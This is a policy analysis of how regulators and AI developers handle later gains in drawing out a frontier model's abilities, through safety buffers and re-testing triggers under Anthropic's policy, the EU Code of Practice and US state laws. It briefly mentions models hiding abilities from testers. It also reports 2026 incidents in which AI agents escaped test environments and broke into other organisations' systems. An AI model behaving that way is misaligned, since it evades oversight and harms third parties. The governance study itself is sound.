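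No later study appears to have tested the forecast, so a regulator who writes 3x into a rule today is relying on Anthropic's informal estimate. Later evidence supports the researchers' doubts more than it supports any particular rate. In the token-budget experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, gains differed so much between benchmarks that an average over all five would have been wrong for each, though those experiments did not measure a yearly rate.

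### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has tried several versions of a buffer and has documented why it changed them. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version of the policy, which took effect in September 2023, included a 6x buffer, a three-month interval between evaluations and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. The buffer had to cover further training as well as better elicitation. Anthropic later estimated progress from all sources together at 35x a year. At that rate, 6x is about six months of progress, so tests every three months would have left some room.

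In October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had kept to these rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days late.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the 6x buffer.

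The last of these matters most for anyone drafting a rule. Anthropic, the company with the most explicit numerical buffer, had found that it could not reliably show whether a model was inside it. It explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions about a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

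Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, dropped the 6x buffer and the 1% rule. It also lengthened the interval to six months, because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of two things had happened since the last one:

- The model was notably better on automated tests in risky domains, which Anthropic defined as 4x or more in effective compute.
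- Six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. An outsider can check a date, and nobody has to agree on a unit. But six months with little progress count the same as six months with a major breakthrough, and a breakthrough in the first week does not bring the test forward. The policy partly covered this case by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, order an assessment at any time.

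The 4x in these versions was the distance between tests, not the distance from the threshold. Before a full assessment was due, a new model could have almost four times the effective compute of the last one tested, plus almost six months of better elicitation. At 3x a year, those six months add a factor of 1.7, so the combined gain could approach 7x, more than the 6x buffer Anthropic had just dropped. As a partial safeguard, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x if a model was only just below a threshold.

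Anthropic replaced the policy's numerical distance from the threshold with a description. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Methods counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Anthropic said that it included headroom in case someone stole the model in the following months or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, but that such effects were very hard to estimate. Assessors also had to informally forecast how elicitation would improve before the next round of tests.

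This wording rightly requires the developer to look ahead, but the word "surprising" is a weakness. If a 5x enhancement appears every year or two, its arrival is not surprising, and the headroom should already cover it. The policy did not specify how unlikely an advance had to be before the developer could leave it out.

The policy could also apply to released models. It provided for preliminary assessments of "new and existing models, as needed", which left the company to decide when they were needed. A model could meet the six-month condition without having changed.

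Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained in the announcement that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A precise buffer below a threshold is of limited use if a company cannot tell which side of the threshold its model is on.

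The new policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so Anthropic reviews older models again even if they have not changed. It must document evaluations and other evidence for each model, though it may analyse similar models together. The section does not require Anthropic to run new elicitation methods on old models, and it sets no numerical buffer.

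Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither condition covers a new scaffold that makes an already public model more dangerous. If such a scaffold appeared just after one report's cut-off date, almost seven months could pass before Anthropic had to consider it in the next report.

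In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, welcome the reports as a source of transparency but point out that the reports rely largely on self-reporting, with independent review required only under narrow conditions. They also explain that under the older system, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Any buffer has the same problem and makes the threshold apply earlier, so a rule that uses one needs someone other than the developer to check the result.

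### Other companies' frameworks

In their December 2025 study, SaferAI researchers graded 12 company frameworks on how they allow for post-training enhancements. No company scored above 50%, and half scored zero. The table compares these grades with two related ones for six of the companies.

| Company | Matching the elicitation of likely attackers | How often it tests | Allowing for enhancements |
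|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |

A framework can guard well against under-elicitation and still do little about later gains. OpenAI received the highest grade for describing how it draws out a model's abilities at the time of a test, but zero for committing to a schedule that would catch later changes. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promises tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but received no credit for its elicitation. If its methods are weak, frequent tests could miss the same capability every time.

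Microsoft's commitment comes closest to a rule for re-testing unchanged models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months to assess progress in enhancements such as fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to judgment, since it allows for updates to safeguards if monitoring after release makes them necessary but sets no fixed schedule for re-testing the safeguards.

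The grades measure what companies have written, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic's grades are also for a version the company has since replaced, and its 100% for frequency is based on the 4x and six-month rules, which no longer apply.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why companies find it hard to commit to more elicitation. Some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which a developer has done enough. A developer could make sure it puts in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as too conservative and a poor use of effort. More elicitation would in any case reduce only the part of the buffer that covers under-elicitation.

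### Jumps in a single domain

Critics of a buffer can argue that a dangerous ability may rise sharply while overall capability barely changes. Suppose a developer tracks effective compute in three equally weighted domains and averages the growth on a logarithmic scale. If a new tool multiplies effective compute by 27 in computer security and has no effect in the other two domains, the average rises by only 3x and stays below a 4x limit.

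The best reply is to set a separate buffer for each dangerous domain, using tests from that domain. The full gain from a security scaffold would then count against the security threshold. This takes more work, since the regulator needs evidence on past gains for every domain. The gain from a single method could also still exceed the buffer.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that its model cannot assist serious cyberattacks, suggests that monitoring how capabilities scale across a model family may provide evidence against sudden jumps. The suggestion concerns models that might hide their abilities from testers. A smooth trend across models of increasing size is little help in predicting how much a new elicitation method would improve one of them, so it is weak support for a small buffer. The paper also treats sufficiently conservative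 thresholds as a way to compensate for doubts about elicitation, and that approach remains useful when the trend is uninformative.

### The lack of an agreed unit

Anthropic called the effective-compute scale an open research question and said it might replace the measure. Like the compute-equivalent gain, the scale breaks down on agent tasks that need a scaffold.

A regulator can calculate the buffer on any scale that allows it to compare the measured capability, the gain and the threshold, such as the score on a fixed test. It could measure the gains by re-running older models with current methods. A model that already completes 90 of 100 tasks can gain only ten more points, however good the new method is, so the test needs enough hard tasks above the threshold.

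The larger difficulty is that setting a reliable buffer requires data from many models. Suppose testers have measured a one-year gain for each of n past models, and the next model's gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds every earlier gain is then 1/(n + 1). A regulator who sets the buffer at the largest past gain therefore needs 19 past models to claim a 5% risk that the next gain will exceed it. With four models, the risk is 20%. Past gains are also not independent, since a single invention can improve a whole generation of models. A buffer based on a handful of re-runs would still be better than one based on an informal guess, but the re-runs would not support a precise probability that the buffer is large enough.

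### The cost of restricting harmless models

A buffer triggers safeguards for some models that would never have crossed the threshold. Their developers pay for these safeguards, and users lose access to features or face more refusals, for no benefit.

For a leading developer, the main drawback of a buffer is having to apply safeguards earlier. If growth across new generations continues at the 35x a year that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, the developer will reach a line 4x below the threshold about five months before the threshold itself. A 6x buffer brings the safeguards forward by six months and a 10x buffer by about eight. This drawback is greater for a developer whose models improve more slowly. At 5x a year, a 4x buffer brings the safeguards forward by ten months.

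When Anthropic could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and reported that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. This is one company's account of its own decision, and Anthropic also warned that the same might not hold at higher capability levels, where some protections could be impossible without help from governments. If a threshold requires such protections, a wide buffer below it could amount to a ban on models that pose little danger.

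A rule can reduce the burden on developers by making the requirements inside the buffer lighter than those at the threshold. In the invented case with a threshold of 60 points, a model that scores between 35 and 50 might need only a re-test every three months and a plan for adding safeguards quickly. Full safeguards would apply from 50. The developer of the model that scored 40 in January could still have released it as it did, but would have had to test it again in April, July and October. The October test, a month after the new scaffold appeared, could have produced the score of 61.

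## Choosing what triggers a re-test: the EU rules

A buffer protects only until the next test, so a rule must also set when that test is due. The trigger can be a date, a change to the model, a new method, evidence from outsiders, or an incident. The EU Code of Practice uses all five, but for new methods it relies heavily on the developer's judgment.

### Five kinds of trigger

A date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone can check whether a report arrived on time. Testing on fixed dates also picks up the combined effect of small improvements that would not have seemed important alone. But it can delay re-testing. If a new method is equally likely to appear at any time and tests take place every six months, the wait for the next test averages three months and can be almost six. Fixed dates also force developers to test models for which nothing has changed.

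Re-testing whenever the model changes works well for the developer's own changes, because the developer can test the new version before customers receive it. But a scaffold that someone else publishes doesn't trigger a re-test.

A trigger tied to new methods gives the shortest delay in detecting later gains. But researchers publish methods all the time, and someone has to decide which ones matter for an older model. A rule can require only a quick test at first, so that a false alarm takes little time. However the rule is worded, this trigger will miss methods that attackers keep secret.

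Outside evidence, another possible trigger, means that someone other than the developer gets a better result from the model. It catches both gains from later methods and under-elicitation in the original tests. But it depends on outsiders having access to the model and a reason to test it, and few re-run old models. A badly run outside test could also force an expensive, unnecessary re-test.

An incident, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model, can reveal an ability that every test missed, even one that depends on a secret method, but too late to protect the first victims. The cause may also be a failed safeguard rather than a rise in what the model can do, so an investigator has to work out which it was.

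The table applies these triggers to the invented model that scored 40 in January and 61 with a scaffold published in September, against a threshold of 60.

| Trigger | When it would lead to a re-test | Main provision in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date (every six months) | The following January | Six-monthly report update, Measure 7.6 |
| Change to the model | Never | Update before the changed model reaches the market, Measure 7.6 |
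| New method | September | Advances in evaluation methods, Measure 7.6 |
| Outside evidence | When an outsider reports the higher score | Access for outside evaluators, Measure 3.5 |
| Incident | After harm or a near miss | Incidents and near misses, Measure 7.6 |

### Quick tests under Measure 1.2

The re-testing provisions are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set them out as chairs and vice-chairs of the independent groups that drafted the Code. The chapter applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

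Before release, the developer of such a model sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the tests and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It is based on a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not.

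Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that the developer chooses, and Measure 1.1 requires the developer to justify its choice in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what a model's setting lets it do, such as the tools and computing power it can use). The suggestions don't include new methods of drawing out a model's abilities, but a developer may add them.

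If a quick test, monitoring or an incident gives cause for concern, the developer must widen the assessment or carry out a full one. It does not have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate". For example, if a new scaffold appears, the developer could keep its analysis of who might attack a power grid and re-run only the security tasks.

The quick tests need not follow Appendix 3, which contains the requirements on elicitation. A developer could therefore run the January scaffold every three months, score 40 every time and never discover that a better scaffold gives 61. A quick test can detect later gains only if the tester uses current methods, so a drafter who copies this provision should require them.

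### Monitoring and outside evaluators under Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor a model on the market, partly in order to find out whether its Model Report needs an update. The duty lasts until the developer stops offering the model, which is a poor fit for open-weight models that stay in use afterwards. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods. Several could bring a new scaffold to the developer's attention:

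- watching software repositories and public forums
- setting up public leaderboards
- paying people who report faults
- supporting outside research on the model.

The developer must take these examples into account but need not use every one. The repository example also concerns "patterns of use", so a developer could read it as covering misuse that has already begun but not a promising tool that nobody has misused yet.

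The AI Office has focused mostly on how people use models after release. At a July 2026 meeting with companies that signed the Code, its staff presented ways to analyse this use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such analysis can show that customers have begun to run a model in longer sessions or with new software, but not what the model would do with a scaffold that no customer has tried.

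Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's written reasoning, if it is available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The last of these matters because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it, so an evaluator who sees only refusals cannot measure the model's ability.

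The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. These protections are strong, but the developer also writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are "adequate", and it does not require anyone to re-test older models when new methods appear.

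### The safety margin and the conditions that end the safety case

Measure 4.1 sets out the safety margin, the Code's version of a buffer. The margin must account for under-elicitation, "capability improvements after the time of assessment", and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose re-tests keep showing that earlier results were too low therefore has to set a larger margin next time.

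The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size, which affects when a developer must act. In the invented case, with a threshold of 60 and a margin of 15 points, the developer's argument for ordinary safeguards holds only below a score of 45. If a scaffold lifts the model to 50, the argument fails even though the model is still ten points below the threshold. Measure 4.2 goes further and requires a developer to act when it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

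Measure 7.2, which requires the developer to state in the Model Report when its justification would no longer hold, is probably the most useful provision for anyone who wants a clear trigger. In the invented case the developer could write:

> This justification no longer holds if any publicly available scaffold brings the model to 45 or more of the 100 tasks.

An outsider could check this condition and hold the developer to it. The developer could instead write "if there are significant advances in elicitation", which nobody could check. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale, so it can press for a better condition before any gain has appeared.

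### What Measure 7.6 requires

Measure 7.6 contains two separate duties. The first depends on events. A developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds, which in shortened form are:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
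2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, extra tools or more inference compute.
3. People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially weakened the relevance of the original tests to real use, have materially improved the state of the art in evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

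A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the update before putting the change on the market. In other cases, it should finish them within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for them.

The second duty depends on the calendar. For models among its most capable on the market, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months. It need not do so if any of these applies:

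- the model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances "have not changed" since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, for every identified risk.

Both duties require redoing the full risk assessment, except for the parts that are still appropriate. An update is therefore an occasion to re-test the model.

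The six-monthly duty covers only a developer's most capable models. An older model that is still on sale may drop out of that group once the developer has released several better ones, and then only the event-based duty applies to it.

### Does a new scaffold change an old model's capabilities?

Suppose an outside group publishes a scaffold that makes a hosted model much better at finding security flaws, while the developer has changed neither the weights nor the service. Whether the developer must send an update six months after its last report depends on whether the model's capabilities or affordances "have not changed".

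On a narrow reading, the model's capabilities have not changed, because the scaffold only revealed what the model could already do, and the developer need not send one. The list of grounds supports this reading because it includes changed capabilities and better evaluation methods as separate items. Listing methods separately would add little if every better method counted as a change in capabilities. According to the glossary, elicitation is meant to accurately measure the capabilities that "can likely be attained", which suggests that they exist before anyone brings them out. One of the recitals, the introductory statements of principle, limits the chapter to models and excludes AI systems, and a model with someone else's scaffold is arguably a system. Another recital is meant to spare developers from duplicating assessments that are still appropriate.

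On a broad reading, adding the scaffold counts as a relevant change, so the update is due. The waiver mentions affordances, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to tools and computing power among them. The examples of material change in Measure 7.6 include extra tools and more inference compute, neither of which alters the weights. The text does not require these additions to come from the developer, and its special deadline for "deliberate" changes by the developer implies that other changes count too.

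An event-based update requires capabilities to have changed "materially", but the waiver omits that word and applies only if they "have not changed". Read literally, even a small change ends the waiver. The glossary also gives some support to the view that better elicitation changes a model's capabilities, since it defines elicitation as work to "enhance" them. The recitals call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of managing risk, and for assessments to consider software that others may foreseeably build the model into.

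The broad reading seems stronger when a scaffold gives the model new tools or far more computing power. A developer could reply that its service always let customers connect such tools, so the model's access to them has not changed. When a scaffold only arranges the model's instructions better, the argument that an affordance has changed is weak, so the broad reading has to rely on the words "capabilities" and "enhance" and on the purpose of the chapter.

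Read literally, the "and/or" in the waiver would excuse a developer whose model had kept the same propensities, even if its capabilities had grown substantially. That would defeat the purpose of the update, so the sensible reading is that all three must be unchanged.

Even on the narrow reading, the waiver lifts only the six-monthly duty. The event-based duty remains, and a scaffold that greatly improves on existing methods meets its ground on evaluation methods. Appendix 3.2 lists scaffolding as part of elicitation, so it is hard to deny that a better scaffold is an advance in evaluation. If customers adopt the scaffold widely, the ground on integration into AI systems may also apply.

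The choice between the readings therefore matters most when a developer has overlooked a new method. On the broad reading, the developer cannot rely on the waiver without finding out whether better methods have changed what the model can do, which in practice means looking for them every six months. On the narrow reading, it can confirm that the weights and the service are the same and send nothing. The event-based duty will not help then either, because its deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware.

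The broad reading leaves it unclear when the update is due. If the developer properly skipped the July update and the scaffold appears in September, more than six months after the developer's last report, the update might be due at once or only at the next six-month date, in January.

A drafter could avoid the dispute by making the waiver depend on a test, for example by letting a developer skip the full update if it has re-run its main evaluations within the past month, using the best publicly available methods, and found no material rise. The AI Office could also settle the dispute over the existing text, because under the recitals developers should interpret the chapter in accordance with the office's guidance. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs asked the office to keep issuing guidance as AI develops, and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly,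 perhaps every two years.

### Words that leave room for judgment

The Code does not define "material" or "materially". In the invented case with a 15-point buffer, a scaffold might raise the score from 40 to 44, 50 or 61. A rise to 61 is plainly material. A rise to 50 should also count, because the developer justified its decision with a margin that no longer exists. At 44, the developer could reasonably say that its margin was enough, though it would have only one point left and good reason to test again soon.

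It is unclear how much evidence amounts to "reasonable grounds". A paper that reports a large gain on a newer model gives some reason to suspect a gain on the old one, but gains can differ widely between models. A quick test is the easiest way to check the old model. The Code does not expressly require one after such a paper, and a developer that runs none may be able to say that it had no reasonable grounds.

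A related dispute is whether an advance in methods is enough by itself to require an update. Measure 7.6 lists such an advance as an example of reasonable grounds, so read literally, it would require updates for every model that a material advance might affect. A developer whose model scored 5 against a threshold of 60 would object that no plausible scaffold could undermine its justification. The end of the same item supports this objection, because it refers to "other reasons" to think the assessment inaccurate, which suggests that an advance in methods matters only when it casts doubt on the old result.

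The Code sets no upper limit on a "reasonable amount of time", though it gives exact periods elsewhere. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluations, for most risks and methods. A drafter could use that figure to set an outer limit of perhaps 90 days for the whole process, which could be extended only if the regulator agrees.

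The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond accepted best practice. Under Appendix 3.2, elicitation in a full assessment must reach at least this level and take account of the scaffolds and tools in known products built on similar models. Because the forefront moves, a developer that runs a full re-test in November must use methods that are state of the art at that time. This requirement is the Code's most direct response to later gains in elicitation, but it applies only once something else has triggered the assessment.

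### From a published scaffold to an updated report

Suppose the developer in the invented case said its justification would end if the model scored 45 with any public scaffold. The dates below are one plausible sequence.

| Date | Event | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | A research group publishes the scaffold | None |
| 15 September | The developer's staff find it in a software repository | The duty to monitor, which has no set frequency |
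| 22 September | A quick test on part of the task set suggests a score well above 45 | The developer's choice |
| 20 October | The full evaluation ends with a score of 61 | 20 business days, the Code's guide for most evaluations |
| 3 November | Managers approve the updated report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| 10 November | The AI Office receives it | Five business days after approval |

The whole process takes ten weeks, and only the last week has a firm deadline. If the developer had noticed the scaffold in December, the report might have arrived in February without a clear breach of Measure 7.6. The AI Office would instead have to argue that the monitoring was inadequate. The Code allows up to 15 extra business days for delivering a report, but only to help a developer place a model on the market, so a developer probably could not use them for a model already on sale.

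Measure 1.2 requires the developer to adjust the safeguards continuously in light of quick tests and monitoring, so it should act on the result of 22 September before the paperwork is complete.

If the developer had put the same scaffold into its own product, it would have had to finish the assessment and the updated report before offering the product to customers. The Code sets the stricter deadline where the developer controls the timing, which is fair, but the model is just as capable when the scaffold comes from someone else, and the public is then exposed for longer.

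### Models exempted by comparison

A developer can avoid some duties by showing that a model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The Code calls the exempted model "similarly safe or safer". It needs no outside evaluators, and it needs no six-monthly updates if the comparison covers every identified risk. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not know of any difference between the two models, such as in their tools, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk.

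The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. A model that qualifies only by its release date may never have been assessed to the Code's standard. In both cases, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A later gain can therefore end a model's status as a reference model even though its weights haven't changed. Suppose the developer used the invented model, with its January score of 40, as the reference for a smaller model that scored 38. On 22 September the quick test gives good reason to think that the reference model's risks are no longer acceptable. Samwald and colleagues would give the developer six months to either find another suitable reference model or meet all the duties it had skipped for the smaller one. That deadline would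 fall on 22 March, almost seven months after the scaffold appeared.

That is a long time, because evidence against the reference model is often evidence against the smaller one too. The event-based duty in Measure 7.6 still requires an earlier update for the smaller model if the developer has grounds to doubt its safety. A better rule would require a quick test of every exempted model as soon as its reference model loses its status.

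If the new scaffold raises the reference model's score only to 44, the model keeps its status, and so does the smaller one. But the smaller model may gain more from the same scaffold. It could reach 50 and still look safe if the developer relies on the January comparison. Developers should retest both models with the same methods before continuing to rely on the exemption.

### The Commission's own powers

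If the Commission relied on developers alone, it would learn only what they chose to look for. The AI Act gives it several ways to act on its own information.

Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The model itself need not have changed, so a new scaffold could be the reason for an alert. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

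The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, either after an alert or on its own initiative. The safety chapter would then apply to the model even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include results on capability tests and the tools a model can use, so a small model that becomes dangerous with a new scaffold could be designated.

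Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may obtain any access suited to the purpose, including access to the weights and the same access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators.

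These powers would let officials re-test the released weights properly, using both the old and new scaffolds, without safeguards or technical limits that distort the comparison. The regulation does not require them to do so at any set time.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

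The implementing regulation adds a faster route for urgent cases. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that tested its model well and could not have known of a new scaffold has not clearly broken the Act, so the Commission might first have to show that the developer failed to respond after learning of the scaffold.

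Another provision fits later gains better because it does not require the model itself to have changed. After the Commission has closed proceedings against a developer, it may reopen them if there is "a significant change to the systemic risks" from the model.

### Signatories and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Measure 7.6 does not directly bind companies that have not signed, but they must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. The safety chapter states that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

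The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

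According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, the requests covered the access that companies gave to outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. These points bear on re-testing because a developer that answers poorly on them is also unlikely to notice a later gain in what its model can do.

The AI Office then turned to incidents during 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the scientific panel. A Commission official told the site that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Companies may contest that view in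 court.

On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Her account is about incidents, not new methods, but it shows the weakness of a deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware, because a company that can miss an attack by its own agents can also miss a scaffold in someone else's repository.

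The Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. Up to early December, there were no reports of the AI Office requiring a developer to re-test an unchanged model because a better method had appeared, so the dispute over the six-monthly waiver remains open.

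Staffing limits how much the office can do without developers' help. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and a separate team to follow technical developments, a job they found nobody at the office had. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With 36 people, the office could re-test a few important models after a major new method appears, but it would have to rely on developers and outside evaluators for the rest.

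## Triggers tied to changes in the model: US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. All three require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. None directly requires re-testing an unchanged model when a better method appears, whereas the EU Code lists such advances among its grounds for an update. But all three laws require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a large developer that promises re-tests in its framework can be obliged to do them.

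### What the three laws require

California was first, with Governor Gavin Newsom approving the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed an amended version of that state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats much of California's text word for word.

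The laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning by the developer but not the compute used to run the model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore come under the laws if its developer fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, but not if a scaffold made it run 80 times as long, no matter how dangerous that made it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to legislate again.

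The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, test their models against them and apply safeguards, but they can choose the tests and thresholds themselves. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

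| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
| Review of the framework | Every year | Every year | Every year, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

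The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of the laws defines a substantial modification. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out this gap in the Illinois Act. Instead, each developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. One company might count only further training, while another might also count new tools and longer running times. New York requires the framework to describe this "in detail", which gives its regulator a better basis for objecting to a vague description.

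### When an outsider publishes a scaffold

Suppose a large frontier developer released the invented model that scored 40 in January, and the model is big enough for these laws to apply. In September, a research group publishes the scaffold that raises its score to 61, above the threshold of 60.

The research group has no duty in any of the three states. The laws apply to those who train frontier models, and writing a scaffold does not involve training one.

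The developer does not have to publish a new transparency report either, because it has not released anything. It only went on offering the same model, and the research group combined that model with the scaffold. This is also the reply to anyone who argues that the model and scaffold together form a modified version because the laws define deployment to include offering a model for "combination with other software". If the developer later builds the scaffold into its own product, and the change counts as substantial under its own criteria, it must publish a report by the release date.

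The yearly review does not require developers to re-test released models when better ways of drawing out their abilities appear. It covers the framework, not the models, so a developer can complete it without running any tests.

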